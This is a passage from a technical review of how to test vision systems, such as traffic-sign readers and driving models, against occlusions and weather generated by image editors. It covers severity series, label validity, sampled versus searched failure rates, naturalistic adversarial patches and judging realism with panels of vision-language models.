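On the 120-pixel sign, the word STOP runs from about 40 to 80 pixels below the top. Snow covering the top 30% of the sign's area ends about 40 pixels down, just where the letters begin. A band of mud with the same area across the middle is 30 pixels high and hides three quarters of the letters' height. A frame of ice ten pixels wide around the edge also covers 30%, hiding the octagonal outline but leaving the word mostly clear.

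A text reader would probably work despite the ice and fail on the mud, while a detector that relies on the outline might do the opposite. It therefore helps to also report the coverage of the part that carries the meaning. For the letters, this is 0% with the snow and about 75% with the mud.

### A severity series

To measure how much snow a system tolerates, the tester needs versions of the same photograph that differ only in the amount of snow. If the snow's position also changes, a system may fail at 20% coverage, succeed at 30% and fail again at 40%, and the tester can't tell whether the amount or the position caused the failures. The tester can avoid this by keeping the photograph, prompt, position and seed (the number that determines the random starting noise) fixed, and extending the snow from the same edge each time.

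With inpainting, a fixed seed doesn't guarantee that existing snow stays the same as the mask grows, because a larger mask changes the network's input. A simple solution is to generate the heaviest version once and blend it into the clean photograph through a series of growing masks, so that each step contains all the snow from the step before. But real light snow may not look like heavy snow with the lower part cut away.

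Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues built a generated severity series for whole scenes. For *CNS-Bench* (2025), they trained small add-ons to a diffusion model that push its pictures towards one of 14 changes, including heavy snow, fog and cartoon style. A multiplier $s$ sets the strength, and the seed stays the same. They switch the add-on off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which settle the layout, so the object keeps its shape as the snow gets heavier. They can then record a failure point for each picture, the lowest strength at which the classifier $f$ no longer gives the correct class $c$:

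$$s^{*} = \min\{\,s : f(X(s)) \neq c\,\}.$$

With snow, failures increased gradually as the strength rose, but with cartoon style most occurred at a strength of about 1.5. In the painting style, one network did better than the others at low strength and worse at high strength, so testing at a single level could have given a misleading ranking. The strength is a generator setting that doesn't correspond to any share of the object's pixels, so a tester who wants a half-covered sign still has to measure the coverage at each step.

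### Two graded tests with simple occluders

The two tests below control the amount of covering exactly, but they use plain shapes drawn by a program instead of generated snow or branches. We can learn something from them about the amount and position of the covering, but very little about realistic texture.

In their military-vehicle test, van Woerden and colleagues covered the pictures in steps of 5%, using dots, a grid of squares, or a grey area that slides in from the left. The percentages refer to the whole picture, not the vehicle, so two occluders may hide very different shares of the vehicle at the same step. If a vehicle fills the middle half of the picture, the sliding area hides none of it at 25% and all of it at 75%, whereas dots hide about a quarter of it at 25% and three quarters at 75%.

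The gap between systems depended on the kind of occluder. The team tested versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to written descriptions. One was a convolutional network, which builds up its view of a picture from small neighbourhoods, and another was a transformer, which compares patches across the whole picture from the start. Both got 34.8% of the clean pictures right. Their scores below are accuracy averaged over all steps, divided by clean accuracy. With the sliding area, the scores were close, at 72.2% and 74.8%. With dots, the convolutional network scored 38.2% and the transformer 60.0%, a difference that a test with only the sliding area would have mostly missed.

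Dividing by the clean accuracy can also mislead. The score is

$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{1}{20\,A_0}\sum_{i=0}^{19}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2},$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy at step $i$ and $A_0$ the clean accuracy. Multiplying it by $A_0$ gives back the average accuracy over the whole range. The last column below does this for a CLIP model that the team also trained on vehicle photographs:

| Extra training | Clean accuracy | NAUC with dots | Average accuracy with dots |
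|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The untrained version is the most robust by NAUC, but the fully trained one was right far more often on average, and van Woerden's team found it at least as accurate at every step. Training only the final layer did reduce accuracy when dots covered 30% of the picture. That version was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the untrained one.

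The other test, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) by Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, used pictures of 30 British traffic signs with 100, 80, 70, 50, 30, 20 or 10% of each sign visible. One opaque rectangle covered the rest, either at a random position or extending up from the bottom edge. Four systems described each image three times, which gave 4,680 answers. All four ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

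Two of the researchers wrote a description of each sign, and GPT-4o also scored the answers against these descriptions from 0 to 10. A second, stricter check tested only whether the answer meant the same as the description. The percentages in the third column are calculated from the published counts.

| Visible | Answers | Scored above 7 | Of these, failed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 217 (60.3%) | 21.7% |
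| 80% | 720 | 319 (44.3%) | 32.0% |
| 70% | 720 | 283 (39.3%) | 27.6% |
| 50% | 720 | 205 (28.5%) | 27.3% |
| 30% | 720 | 54 (7.5%) | 63.0% |
| 20% | 720 | 66 (9.2%) | 54.5% |
| 10% | 720 | 37 (5.1%) | 54.1% |

Good answers became rare when visibility fell to somewhere between 50% and 30%. The slight recovery at 20% may be chance, or the random rectangles may have landed on less important parts. Scores fell more gradually when the rectangle rose from the bottom, which Noe and colleagues attribute to the text and symbols in the upper part of the signs. On a no-stopping sign, the hours "8–20" stayed visible until about 30% of the picture was left.

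The last column suggests that when little of the sign is visible, plausible guesses often get high marks. The stricter check may be too strict, though. One of the researchers reviewed 49 answers and accepted 17 that the check had rejected.

The researchers did not measure how many of the signs a person could have read. When only 10% of a sign is visible, it may be impossible to identify.

### When the right answer is no longer readable

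Most occlusion tests reuse the label of the clean photograph. That label is valid only if it is still correct after the edit and a person can still work it out from the picture. Suppose a patch of snow hides the first digit of a 30 sign. The limit on that road is still 30, but the picture would look the same if the sign were a 50 or an 80. If a system answers "80", its error isn't a robustness failure, because a driver who doesn't know the road could make the same mistake.

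The snow may hide only 15% of the sign. A stop sign can stay readable with far more of it covered, because its shape and colour identify it without the word. So a single coverage limit would be too strict for some signs and too loose for others.

Generated edits can also make the label wrong. If the model repaints a visible 3 on a 30 sign as an 8, the picture shows an 80 sign, and the test would record an error for a system that correctly answers "80".

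### How often generated tests lose their label

Software engineers have studied this problem in programs that generate test images for classifiers. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They separate validity from realism, since an edited picture of a dog may look very unnatural and still obviously show a dog.

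Researchers compared five generators, none of them a diffusion model, on handwritten digits, house numbers and ordinary photographs. The generators altered each image until a classifier changed its answer. Two people from a group of 220 then said what each image showed, and the researchers set aside images on which the two disagreed about validity. All the house-number tests started from a 5. People judged 81% of the results valid on average, but only 38% of the valid ones still showed a 5. People accepted 90% of the house numbers made by one generator, Sinvad, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The classifier may have read the new digit correctly in many of the Sinvad images counted as classifier failures.

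DeepXplore, the generator closest to an occlusion test, adds small patches of random pixels and changes the brightness. Of its valid house-number images, 79% still showed the original 5, the highest share among the generators compared.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic checks, which matched people's judgments 78% of the time. These checks measure how much an image resembles the classifier's training data, so they can't detect when a 5 has become a 1. Image quality scores have a similar limit. *TestifAI* (2026) reports that an image people can identify and one they can't may get the same score on a common measure of distance from unaltered pictures.

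Two years later, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared diffusion models with two older kinds of generator and had 364 people judge the results. The table covers the diffusion model's images when the program altered them in larger steps.

| What the images should show | Images that fooled the classifier | Valid according to both judges | Valid with the label kept | Usable share |
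|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 13.8% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4.2% |
| Animals and vehicles (tiny photographs) | 87 | 54 | 37 | 42.5% |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 | 52.9% |
| Pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86.3% |

The usable share in the last column is a minimum, because images the judges disagreed on were counted as unusable. Even so, the results for numbers are poor. An older type of generator, a generative adversarial network, did better on house numbers, with 15 usable images out of 83. Maryam and colleagues think the digit images are too small and simple for a diffusion model to show its strengths. Another reason is probably that a stroke or two can turn one digit into another, while few things look much like a pizza. Speed-limit signs have the same weakness as house numbers.

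*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) reports better figures for its own diffusion-based tool, HyNeA. Twenty people judged whether generated pictures showed the intended object, answering yes, no or unsure. The label still held in 78.7% of cases with HyNeA, 46.3% with another diffusion-based generator and 28.7% with an older kind of generator. People were unsure about 2.5% of HyNeA's pictures and 7.5% of the others. The evidence is thin because the comparison used 20 pictures from HyNeA and only four from the other diffusion-based generator, and the judges agreed only moderately.

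All these rates probably overstate the risk for a snow-covered sign. The generators kept changing an image until the classifier gave a different answer, and turning a 5 into a 6 is an easy way to do that. Snow painted inside a mask doesn't change the rest of the sign. Still, the studies show that a tester can't assume the original label is still correct.

### Keeping unreadable images from counting as failures

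The most direct way to check whether a label still holds is to show people the edited pictures without the originals and ask them to read the sign. Nobody should see the same sign at two levels of coverage, because they might remember it from the less covered version. The possible answers have to include "can't read it", or people will guess. When two people disagree, the sign is probably close to the limit of readability, so the picture should go to a third person rather than be removed automatically.

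The results give a human baseline for each level of coverage, much like the one Kassaw's team obtained for real occlusions. Suppose that at 30% coverage people read 98 of 100 signs and the system reads 80, while at 70% people read 50 and the system reads 45. The system is much less accurate at 70%, but it is only 5 points below people there, compared with 18 points at 30%, so an engineer should start with the errors at 30%.

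The system should also be allowed to answer "unreadable". For a driving system, this is the right answer when snow hides the only digit that matters, and it is far safer than a wrong speed limit. But in the British sign test, the guidelines for the researcher's own review gave a refusal 0 out of 10, the same as a nonsensical answer.

A program can often catch edits that alter the sign by comparing the uncovered part with the original and rejecting the picture if letters have moved, changed or disappeared. A panel of vision-language models, like those testers use to judge realism, could also screen for unreadable signs, but it might fail on the same pictures as the system under test.

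A filter that is too strict removes hard pictures along with invalid ones. Dünkel and colleagues measured this on generated pictures that people had labelled. A filter that used CLIP to compare each picture with the name of its class removed 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the right object, but also 36% of the valid ones. The classifier's accuracy then seemed to fall less than on the set filtered by people. Their own filter combines four comparisons, two with text and two with the unaltered picture, and rejects a picture if at least two of them flag it. It removed 88% of the invalid pictures and 12% of the valid ones, and the measured drop in accuracy was close to the drop on the hand-filtered set. In a later check, people found that about 1% of the remaining pictures showed the wrong thing.

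Testers should therefore choose the pictures before they run the system, and publish how many they removed at each level of coverage. If people can read 60 of 100 heavily covered signs, and the system gets 45 of those right and none of the others, its accuracy is 75% on the readable signs and 45% on all of them. The 75% is the better measure of the system's fault, while the 45% shows how often it would be right on a road where signs are that badly covered.

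## Ordinary occlusions and occlusions searched for because they cause errors

A tester can put randomly chosen stickers on photographs of stop signs to measure how often a vision system misreads the signs. The tester can also keep trying stickers until one makes the system fail, but this search only shows whether a failure is possible. People often confuse the results because both methods produce a collection of pictures that the system got wrong.

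### An average and a maximum

Let $x$ be a clean photograph, $o$ an occluder, and $e(x,o)$ the error, which is 1 if the system gives the wrong answer when $o$ is added to $x$ and 0 if it gives the right one. In a sampling test, the occluders come from a stated distribution $D$, and the result is an average ($\mathbb{E}$) over photographs and occluders:

$$R_{\text{sample}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big[e(x,o)\big].$$

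In a search, the tester chooses a set $S$ of allowed occluders, such as all stickers that cover at most 10% of the sign, and looks for the worst one for each photograph:

$$R_{\text{search}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{o\in S} e(x,o)\Big].$$

The maximum is 1 if even a single sticker in the set makes the system fail.

Suppose a tester puts each of 200 stickers on each of 100 signs, and the system misreads 400 of the 20,000 pictures. The sampled failure rate is 2%. The searched failure rate is the share of signs that the system misreads with at least one of the stickers. If the failures are spread evenly, the system misreads every sign with four of the stickers, and the searched rate is 100%. If they all come from two badly faded signs, the searched rate is 2%. If each sticker independently has a 2% chance of causing an error on each sign, the expected searched rate is $1-0.98^{200}$, or about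 98%.

The searched rate also grows with the number of stickers. If each sticker independently had the same 2% chance of causing an error, the rate would be 18% for 10 stickers and 64% for 50. A search result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports how large the search was. A search that finds no errors doesn't prove that the system is safe, since a longer or cleverer search might find some.

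The sampled rate doesn't grow in this way, but it depends heavily on $D$. A system might misread 1% of signs under light snow, 20% under moderate snow and 70% under heavy snow. If 80% of snowy signs have light snow, 15% moderate and 5% heavy, the failure rate is 7.3%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 30.3%. Random seeds produce whatever mix of snow levels the image model tends to generate, which may not match the real proportions, so the tester has to get those from road surveys or weather records, or report each level separately.

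### Sampling with edited photographs

Most sampling tests made by generative editing change the weather, the season or an object's appearance rather than hiding part of the object behind a local occluder, so their scores don't apply to cases such as a half-covered sign. But they show how much a result can depend on the conditions, the editor and the filter.

*Cityscape-Adverse* (Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues, 2024) used an instruction-based image editor to redo 500 street photographs, each with a label for every pixel, in eight conditions. The prompts were short, such as "change the weather to rainy". Human reviewers then removed pictures in which the scene had changed or the effect looked wrong, giving more weight to layout than to perfect realism, and kept 3,920 of the 4,000. The study tested six segmentation models, which label every pixel, on the remaining pictures. The overlap scores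 below (intersection over union) are averages over the six models.

| Condition | Pictures kept | All classes | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| Spring | 493 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Fog | 478 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| Dawn | 500 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Rain | 495 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| Autumn | 466 | 63.2 | 65.5 |
| Night | 500 | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| Sunny | 500 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| Snow | 488 | 41.8 | 47.5 |

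The eight conditions average about 62, but this average doesn't represent any real place because it weights sunny days and snowfall equally.

In the "sunny" row, the score for traffic signs fell almost as much as it did with snow, even though sunshine is hardly bad weather for a camera. Hard shadows and glare may explain some of this. The editor may also have redrawn small details such as signs when it changed the light, although the people checking the pictures accepted every sunny one. With snow, the score for grass and bare ground fell from 64.8 to 5.4, but it isn't obvious that a model is wrong when it fails to find grass under snow.

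The team also ran the same kinds of model, trained only on the original photographs, on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken in bad and clear weather. Averaging their published scores gives a drop of about 12 points from clear weather to snow and 38 points from clear weather to night. On the edited pictures, the drop was larger for snow (37 points) than for night (17 points). The real photographs are an imperfect comparison, since the models scored higher on the foggy ones than on the clear ones, so the scenes must differ in more than weather. Even so, anyone using the edited pictures to decide whether snow or darkness was the bigger problem would probably have chosen wrongly.

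The choice of editing method can matter as much as the choice of weather. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods on four systems that keep a simulated car in its lane. The first was instruction editing. The second was inpainting, which kept the road and repainted everything else. The third followed inpainting with a refinement step, in which a diffusion model reworked the whole picture, guided by the edges in the original, so that the old and new parts matched better.

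The team listed 52 conditions and tested driving in nine: sunny, summer, afternoon, autumn, desert, winter, dust storm, forest and night. A program compared the outline of the road before and after each edit and rejected the picture if the road had changed too much. Diffusion models were too slow for driving, so the team trained a faster network to imitate each combination of method and condition. The simulator computed the car's movements as usual, but the driving system received the altered pictures, so a steering mistake affected what the car met next. Over 108 runs, the cars left the lane or hit something 600 times.

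| Method | Edits rejected by the road check | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

The same nine conditions produced over four times as many failures with instruction editing as with either kind of inpainting. People also rated the instruction edits as the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the low realism may have caused the driving systems to make errors, but they also found that these pictures differed more from the systems' training data. A strange-looking night scene might be a bad picture of an ordinary night or a good picture of an unusually dark one, and the failure count doesn't show which. Choosing an image editor because it finds the most failures would therefore be a mistake.

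The road check also made mistakes. People agreed on whether the road had stayed the same in 87 pairs of pictures, and the checker wrongly accepted 3 of those pairs. The paper reports this as a 3% rate of wrong acceptances, but people saw a changed road in only 23 of the pairs, so the checker missed 13% of the changed roads.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, came closer to a local edit. Their program, Gen4Seg, can confine a change to one object by means of a mask. It might turn a red bus blue or make it out of wood, and it can also shrink or move an object, or change the weather or style of the whole picture. The team edited photographs from two public collections, Pascal VOC and COCO, and tested 13 models. The average overlap scores for the changes in appearance were:

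| Edit | Pascal | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Reconstruction only | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Material | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style | 76.2 | 35.6 |

The "reconstruction only" pictures went through the diffusion model with an unchanged description. This caused a small loss, which Yin and colleagues call negligible next to the effect of the edits. That is fair for material on the Pascal photographs, but for colour the reconstruction accounts for 1.2 of the 4 points lost between the original and the edited pictures. They also conclude that all the models are most vulnerable to changes of material, but on COCO both weather and style caused larger losses. Shrinking or moving the object caused smaller losses, averaging at most about 3.5 points in either collection.

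The test favored simple scenes with a large object and as little occlusion as possible, which limits what it can show about occlusion. It also used a separate model to filter the edited pictures, excluding pixels where that model's error was more than twice, or less than half, its usual level for that class. This removes badly painted areas, but it probably also removes well-painted areas that were hard for the model. A tester who filtered snowy signs this way could lose some of the failures the test was meant to count.

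Some of the findings may still apply to local occluders. In both *Cityscape-Adverse* and the Gen4Seg appearance tests, transformers lost less performance than convolutional networks. Van Woerden's team saw the same with grey dots, but hardly at all with the sliding area. So a transformer might handle scattered snow better than a convolutional network, but have little advantage when snow covers the sign from one edge. That would need to be tested, ideally with two image editors, since a ranking that changes with the editor isn't very useful.

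### Searching for natural-looking failures

A search that can freely change every pixel of a sticker usually produces a garish, noisy pattern. The pattern may fool a detector, but it doesn't look like an ordinary sticker or patch of dirt. One way to get more natural results is to have an image generator draw the sticker and to search only over the generator's inputs.

The search program gives a generator $G$ a list of numbers $z$, measures how wrong the vision system is about the resulting photograph, and adjusts the numbers. A well-trained generator mostly draws things that resemble its training pictures, so the sticker might look like a flower or a dog. The search also has far fewer values to adjust, because a generator may need only a few hundred numbers, while a colour sticker of 200 × 200 pixels has 120,000 values. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023) gives this smaller number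 of values as its reason for using a generator to search for printable patterns that hide people from a detector.

In general terms, two aims compete:

$$\max_{z}\;\Big[\,\text{error}\big(x\oplus G(z)\big)\;-\;\lambda\cdot\text{unnaturalness}\big(G(z)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x\oplus G(z)$ is the photograph with the generated sticker on it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of looking natural. If $\lambda$ is zero, the search optimizes only for error and may push the generator into drawing something very unnatural. If $\lambda$ is very large, the sticker looks natural but causes no errors. Some methods have no separate term for naturalness and rely on the generator alone to keep the sticker natural, or limit how far the search may move from ordinary inputs.

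The early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs). Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, searched for patches among the images that a GAN pretrained on natural images could generate. In several surveys, people found these patches much more realistic than those from earlier methods, and the patches fooled detectors about as well. Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, compared this approach with training a new generator to produce patches. The pretrained generator produced realistic patches that worked about as well as the usual noisy ones. They also point out that most studies put the patch on top of the object, and that making a detector miss objects near the patch is harder. A patch beside an object hides none of it, so any failure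 has to come from the patch's pattern.

Researchers then moved to diffusion models. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used one to draw patches and reported better-looking results than similar methods. Chen, Gao and colleagues altered whole photographs in *AdvDiffuser*. At each step, the diffusion model removes some noise, and the search then makes a small change that increases the classifier's error. The next denoising step removes much of what looks unnatural in that change. A mask keeps the areas that identify the main object close to the original, so most of the changes fall elsewhere.

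On 1,000 photographs altered this way, the accuracy of four classifiers fell to between 0.0% and 0.6%. Three of the four had been trained to resist small malicious changes, and could still classify 29% to 38% of images correctly under a standard attack of that kind. The altered photographs had a structural similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means identical. By comparison, the lightest setting of computed dirt in *Occluded nuScenes* lowered that score by 0.43, yet the driving models there lost much less of their performance. The tasks are different, but a change searched for because it causes errors can clearly reduce accuracy greatly while hiding almost nothing.

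*AdvDiffuser* preserves the target object and changes its surroundings, so it doesn't test occlusion. *NatADiff* (2025) goes further and generates entire images without starting from a photograph. This makes the search less constrained but leaves the tester without a clean version for comparison. Of the recent methods, camouflage is probably the closest to a sticker on a sign. Fang (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Object Detection*, treats it as an image-editing problem and reports that the camouflage looked less conspicuous to people and also worked against detectors whose internals the search couldn't access.

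Pictures described as "natural" may not look natural to people. According to *How Real Is Real?* (2024), few publications on searches of this kind had tested their pictures on people, and none had statistically significant results. *SCOOTER* (2025) later had people compare six methods, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models. The diffusion methods generally did better, but the simplest colour method beat four of the other five.

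### Why a searched failure has no rate

If a program searches for a harmful sticker by building each attempt on the errors caused by earlier ones, its attempts aren't random. The number of attempts it needs, say 3,000, therefore measures how efficient the program is, but not what fraction of stickers are harmful or how often a driver will come across a harmful one.

To calculate a rate, the tester would have to know how likely each sticker is to appear on a real sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, says that each patch attack has its own plausibility, which is hard to estimate automatically, and that many possible patches have no practical relevance.

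A tester can measure how much a failure depends on the exact details of the occlusion. Suppose a search finds that a leaf over the lower left of the sign makes the system misread the sign as a speed limit. The tester can then make a hundred random variations, with the leaf a few pixels higher, slightly larger or a different shade of brown. If the system fails on 70 of them, real leaves could plausibly cause the same failure. If it fails on only two, the failure depends on a combination of details that will hardly ever occur by accident. Neither number is a failure rate for real roads, but the first result would justify a sampling test with leaves.

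### Faults of the generator

A search program measures only how wrong the vision system's answer is, so it can't distinguish errors caused by the sticker from errors caused by the image model damaging the picture of the sign while adding the sticker.

Suppose an image model paints a random sticker on a sign in each of 10,000 pictures and spoils the sign in 1% of them, perhaps by garbling the letters next to the sticker. The vision system fails on all 100 spoiled signs and on 2% of the other 9,900 (198 signs). A sampling test would then measure a failure rate of 2.98% instead of 2%, which is a tolerable error. But suppose a search keeps only the 50 pictures with the largest errors. If garbled letters confuse the system more than stickers do, all 50 could be spoiled signs, and the search would have found only the image model's mistakes.

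A stronger search makes this worse. A program that picks the worst of a hundred random pictures stays within the generator's usual output, but a program that adjusts the inputs thousands of times can reach inputs for which the generator produces poor pictures, and it will stay there if those pictures cause large errors. The house numbers that turned into other digits in Riccio and Tonella's study came from searches of this kind.

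Conversely, a search for faults in an image generator can find faults in the classifier used to check its pictures. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) looked for inputs that make a diffusion model leave out the object requested in the prompt, and used a classifier to detect when the object was missing. Most of the worst-scoring pictures did contain the object, but the classifier had failed to recognise it. The researchers then combined several classifiers, so that a picture counted as a failure only if all of them missed the object. After that, people attributed more than 80% of the failures to the diffusion model.

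An occlusion tester could use several generators to check whether a failure is due to the vision system or to one generator. If the system fails on a sign with a leaf painted by one model, the tester can have another model paint a similar leaf in the same place. If the system fails again, the fault is probably in the vision system. The tester can also paste only the generated pixels inside the mask into the original photograph, so that changes elsewhere in the picture can't cause the errors that the search finds. A person should check every picture the search returns, because a search collects the image model's worst mistakes. For a random sample, checking fewer pictures may be enough.

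### When someone chooses the sticker

The worst case still matters because a person, unlike snow, can put a sticker where it will do the most harm. In the example with 200 stickers and 100 signs, a vandal who knew which four stickers worked on a particular sign could use one of them, even though the other 196 were harmless. A sampled failure rate of 2% would give the carmaker no protection against that person.

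How worried the carmaker should be depends on what the person could know and do. *AdvDiffuser* used full access to the classifier's inner workings, and a vandal is unlikely to have that access. But the search in *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* needed only the detector's outputs, and Fang reports success against detectors without even those. The allowed set $S$ should therefore match what a realistic attacker could do, such as print one sticker of up to 20 centimetres and stick it anywhere on the front of the sign. It should exclude changes to the sky behind the sign, which nobody can make with a sticker.

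*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Natural-looking patches were hard to stop, which the paper traces to the kinds of picture they resemble rather than to the fine-grained noise that researchers usually blame. Training on these images improved existing defences. But attacks designed against a particular defence could still get past many of them, so a defence that withstands existing patches may fail against one designed to beat it.

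## Measuring whether a generated occlusion looks real

If a vision system misreads a stop sign covered in digitally added snow that could not occur in reality, testers learn little about how the system would perform on winter roads. They therefore try to measure how realistic their edited images are. "Realistic" has two meanings here, and an image can be realistic in one sense but not the other.

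A picture is realistic in the first sense if a viewer can't tell it from a photograph, and a set of pictures is realistic in the second sense if it matches a set of real photographs statistically, with the same range of textures, positions and light. Suppose a tester makes 100 pictures of signs, all with the same neat cap of fresh snow. Each may pass for a photograph, but the set contains no slush or wind-blown crust. The lens dirt that Uřičář's team generated probably had this kind of fault, since it fooled people but lacked the variety of real dirt.

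### Asking people

The obvious way to test the first kind of realism is to mix edited pictures with untouched photographs and ask people which ones were edited. The untouched photographs are necessary because some people suspect that pictures are edited even when they aren't.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tested how well 153 people could spot inpainted photographs. Their accuracy was 63.8%, but fell to 56.2% when the researchers restored the original pixels outside the mask. Restoring those pixels therefore makes an edit harder to spot, but not impossible. The study used three old image generators, and current ones would probably fool more people.

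A viewer may also miss an edit by not looking at it. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) showed 59 people 60 scenes, some with one object replaced. The new object covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the picture and was either plausible, such as a cat in place of a dog, or implausible, such as a toaster. Webcams recorded roughly where people looked. People spent about 16% of their viewing time on the small edits and 60% on the large ones. Size had much less effect on whether they judged the picture correctly than on where they looked. Plausibility affected their judgements more, and an implausible object roughly doubled the odds of a correct one. Overall, people recognised only about half of the edited pictures as edited.

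The exact effects are uncertain because the statistical model didn't account for some scenes being harder than others. Replacing a dog is also a different task from covering a sign. But snow on a sign is a small, plausible edit, the kind that people in this experiment tended to miss. Viewers who accept a picture of a whole street as real may never have looked at the sign.

### A jury of vision-language models

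Asking people to judge the images is slow when a tester changes the prompt every day, so a vision-language model (VLM), which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, usually replaces them. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes the common setup, in which the VLM receives the original picture, the instruction and the result. It gives one score for how natural the result looks and another for whether the result follows the instruction without changing anything else. Several VLMs used together in this way are called a VLM jury.

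Ruck and colleagues at the London company Advai used a jury to compare six ways of adding weather to driving photographs. They took 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC and used each method to make a foggy, a rainy, a snowy and a night version of every photograph. Two methods were rule-based software libraries, imgaug and albumentations. The other four were image models that edit from written instructions: Flux Kontext (Black Forest Labs), Qwen Image Edit Plus (Alibaba), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) and GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI). All four received the same instructions. The weather covered the whole scene, so the experiment didn't test local occluders such as snow on a sign.

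The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each saw the original photograph beside the edited version and answered yes only if the weather looked real and the scene was otherwise the same. With 40 photographs, four weather conditions and three judges, each method received 480 judgements. The judges also saw 40 real photographs of each condition. The table gives the share of yes answers, with ≈ marking figures calculated from the published averages and rejection counts.

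| Method | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.975 | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.948 |
| Gemini | 0.924 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.958 | 0.902 |
| OpenAI | 0.916 | 0.817 | 0.858 | 0.840 | 0.858 |
| Flux | 0.739 | ≈0.66 | 0.925 | 0.176 | 0.626 |
| imgaug | 0.617 | ≈0.19 | ≈0.08 | 0.158 | 0.263 |
| albumentations | 0.642 | ≈0.17 | 0.033 | 0.125 | 0.242 |
| Real photographs | 0.992 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 1.000 | ≈0.96 |

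Qwen's acceptance rate was 3.6 times that of imgaug, the better of the two libraries. The libraries came close to an editing model only on fog, where lowering the contrast produces much of the effect. Flux did as well as Qwen on snow but made many of its night scenes almost black.

The published 95% interval for Qwen runs from 0.927 to 0.967, which is about as wide as 480 independent judgements would give. But these judgements cover only 40 street scenes, and three judges looking at the same picture will often agree, so the real uncertainty is larger. It is still too small to cast doubt on the gap between editors and libraries. The ranking of the editors is less certain, and newer versions of most of them have since appeared.

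### Why the judges said no

Each judge gave a reason for its answer, and three language models classified the reasons for the 1,036 rejections. For imgaug, unrealistic appearance was the only reason in 97.5% of these classifications. One judge criticized the fog from albumentations as a uniform white layer that faded the foreground nearly as much as the distant buildings.

The editors with the best-looking weather were faulted more often for changing the scene than for appearance. For Qwen's edits, 66.7% of the classifications cited only a change to the scene, and for OpenAI's, 74.0% did. In one of Qwen's foggy pictures, a black car and a white van had disappeared from the road, which can make the original label wrong even if the fog looks good. Gemini's edits fit this pattern less well, since 58.2% of the classifications for them cited only appearance.

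These percentages depend heavily on one judge. Of Qwen's 25 rejections, 24 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one came from the other two judges combined. So at least one judge almost certainly accepted the picture with the missing vehicles. A majority vote would have made this worse, because two lenient judges would have outvoted the one that detected the problem. It would be better to ask the judges about the weather and the scene separately, as Ruck's team also suggests, and have a person check any picture in which even one judge reports a missing object.

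### One judge much stricter than the others

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of the real photographs, more than either of the other judges, but only 43.8% of the edited ones. Claude accepted 75.9% of the edited photographs and GPT-4o accepted 72.2%. Gemini's rate on edited photographs was low partly because it rejected almost all of those made by the rule-based libraries. Its acceptance rate averaged 65% across the four generative editors.

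Ruck's team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two judges gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed if each had answered at random at its own acceptance rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the edited pictures, kappa was 0.69 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 for Claude and Gemini.

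The judges' different acceptance rates help to explain the low kappa of 0.37. Claude and Gemini would have agreed on 47% of the pictures by chance, so this kappa means that they agreed on about 66%. They couldn't have agreed on more than 68%, because Claude's acceptance rate was 32 percentage points higher than Gemini's. The pictures that Gemini accepted and Claude rejected must therefore make up less than 1% of the total. The two judges mostly used much the same scale, with a stricter threshold for Gemini, which also explains why the four editors came out in the same order with or without Gemini.

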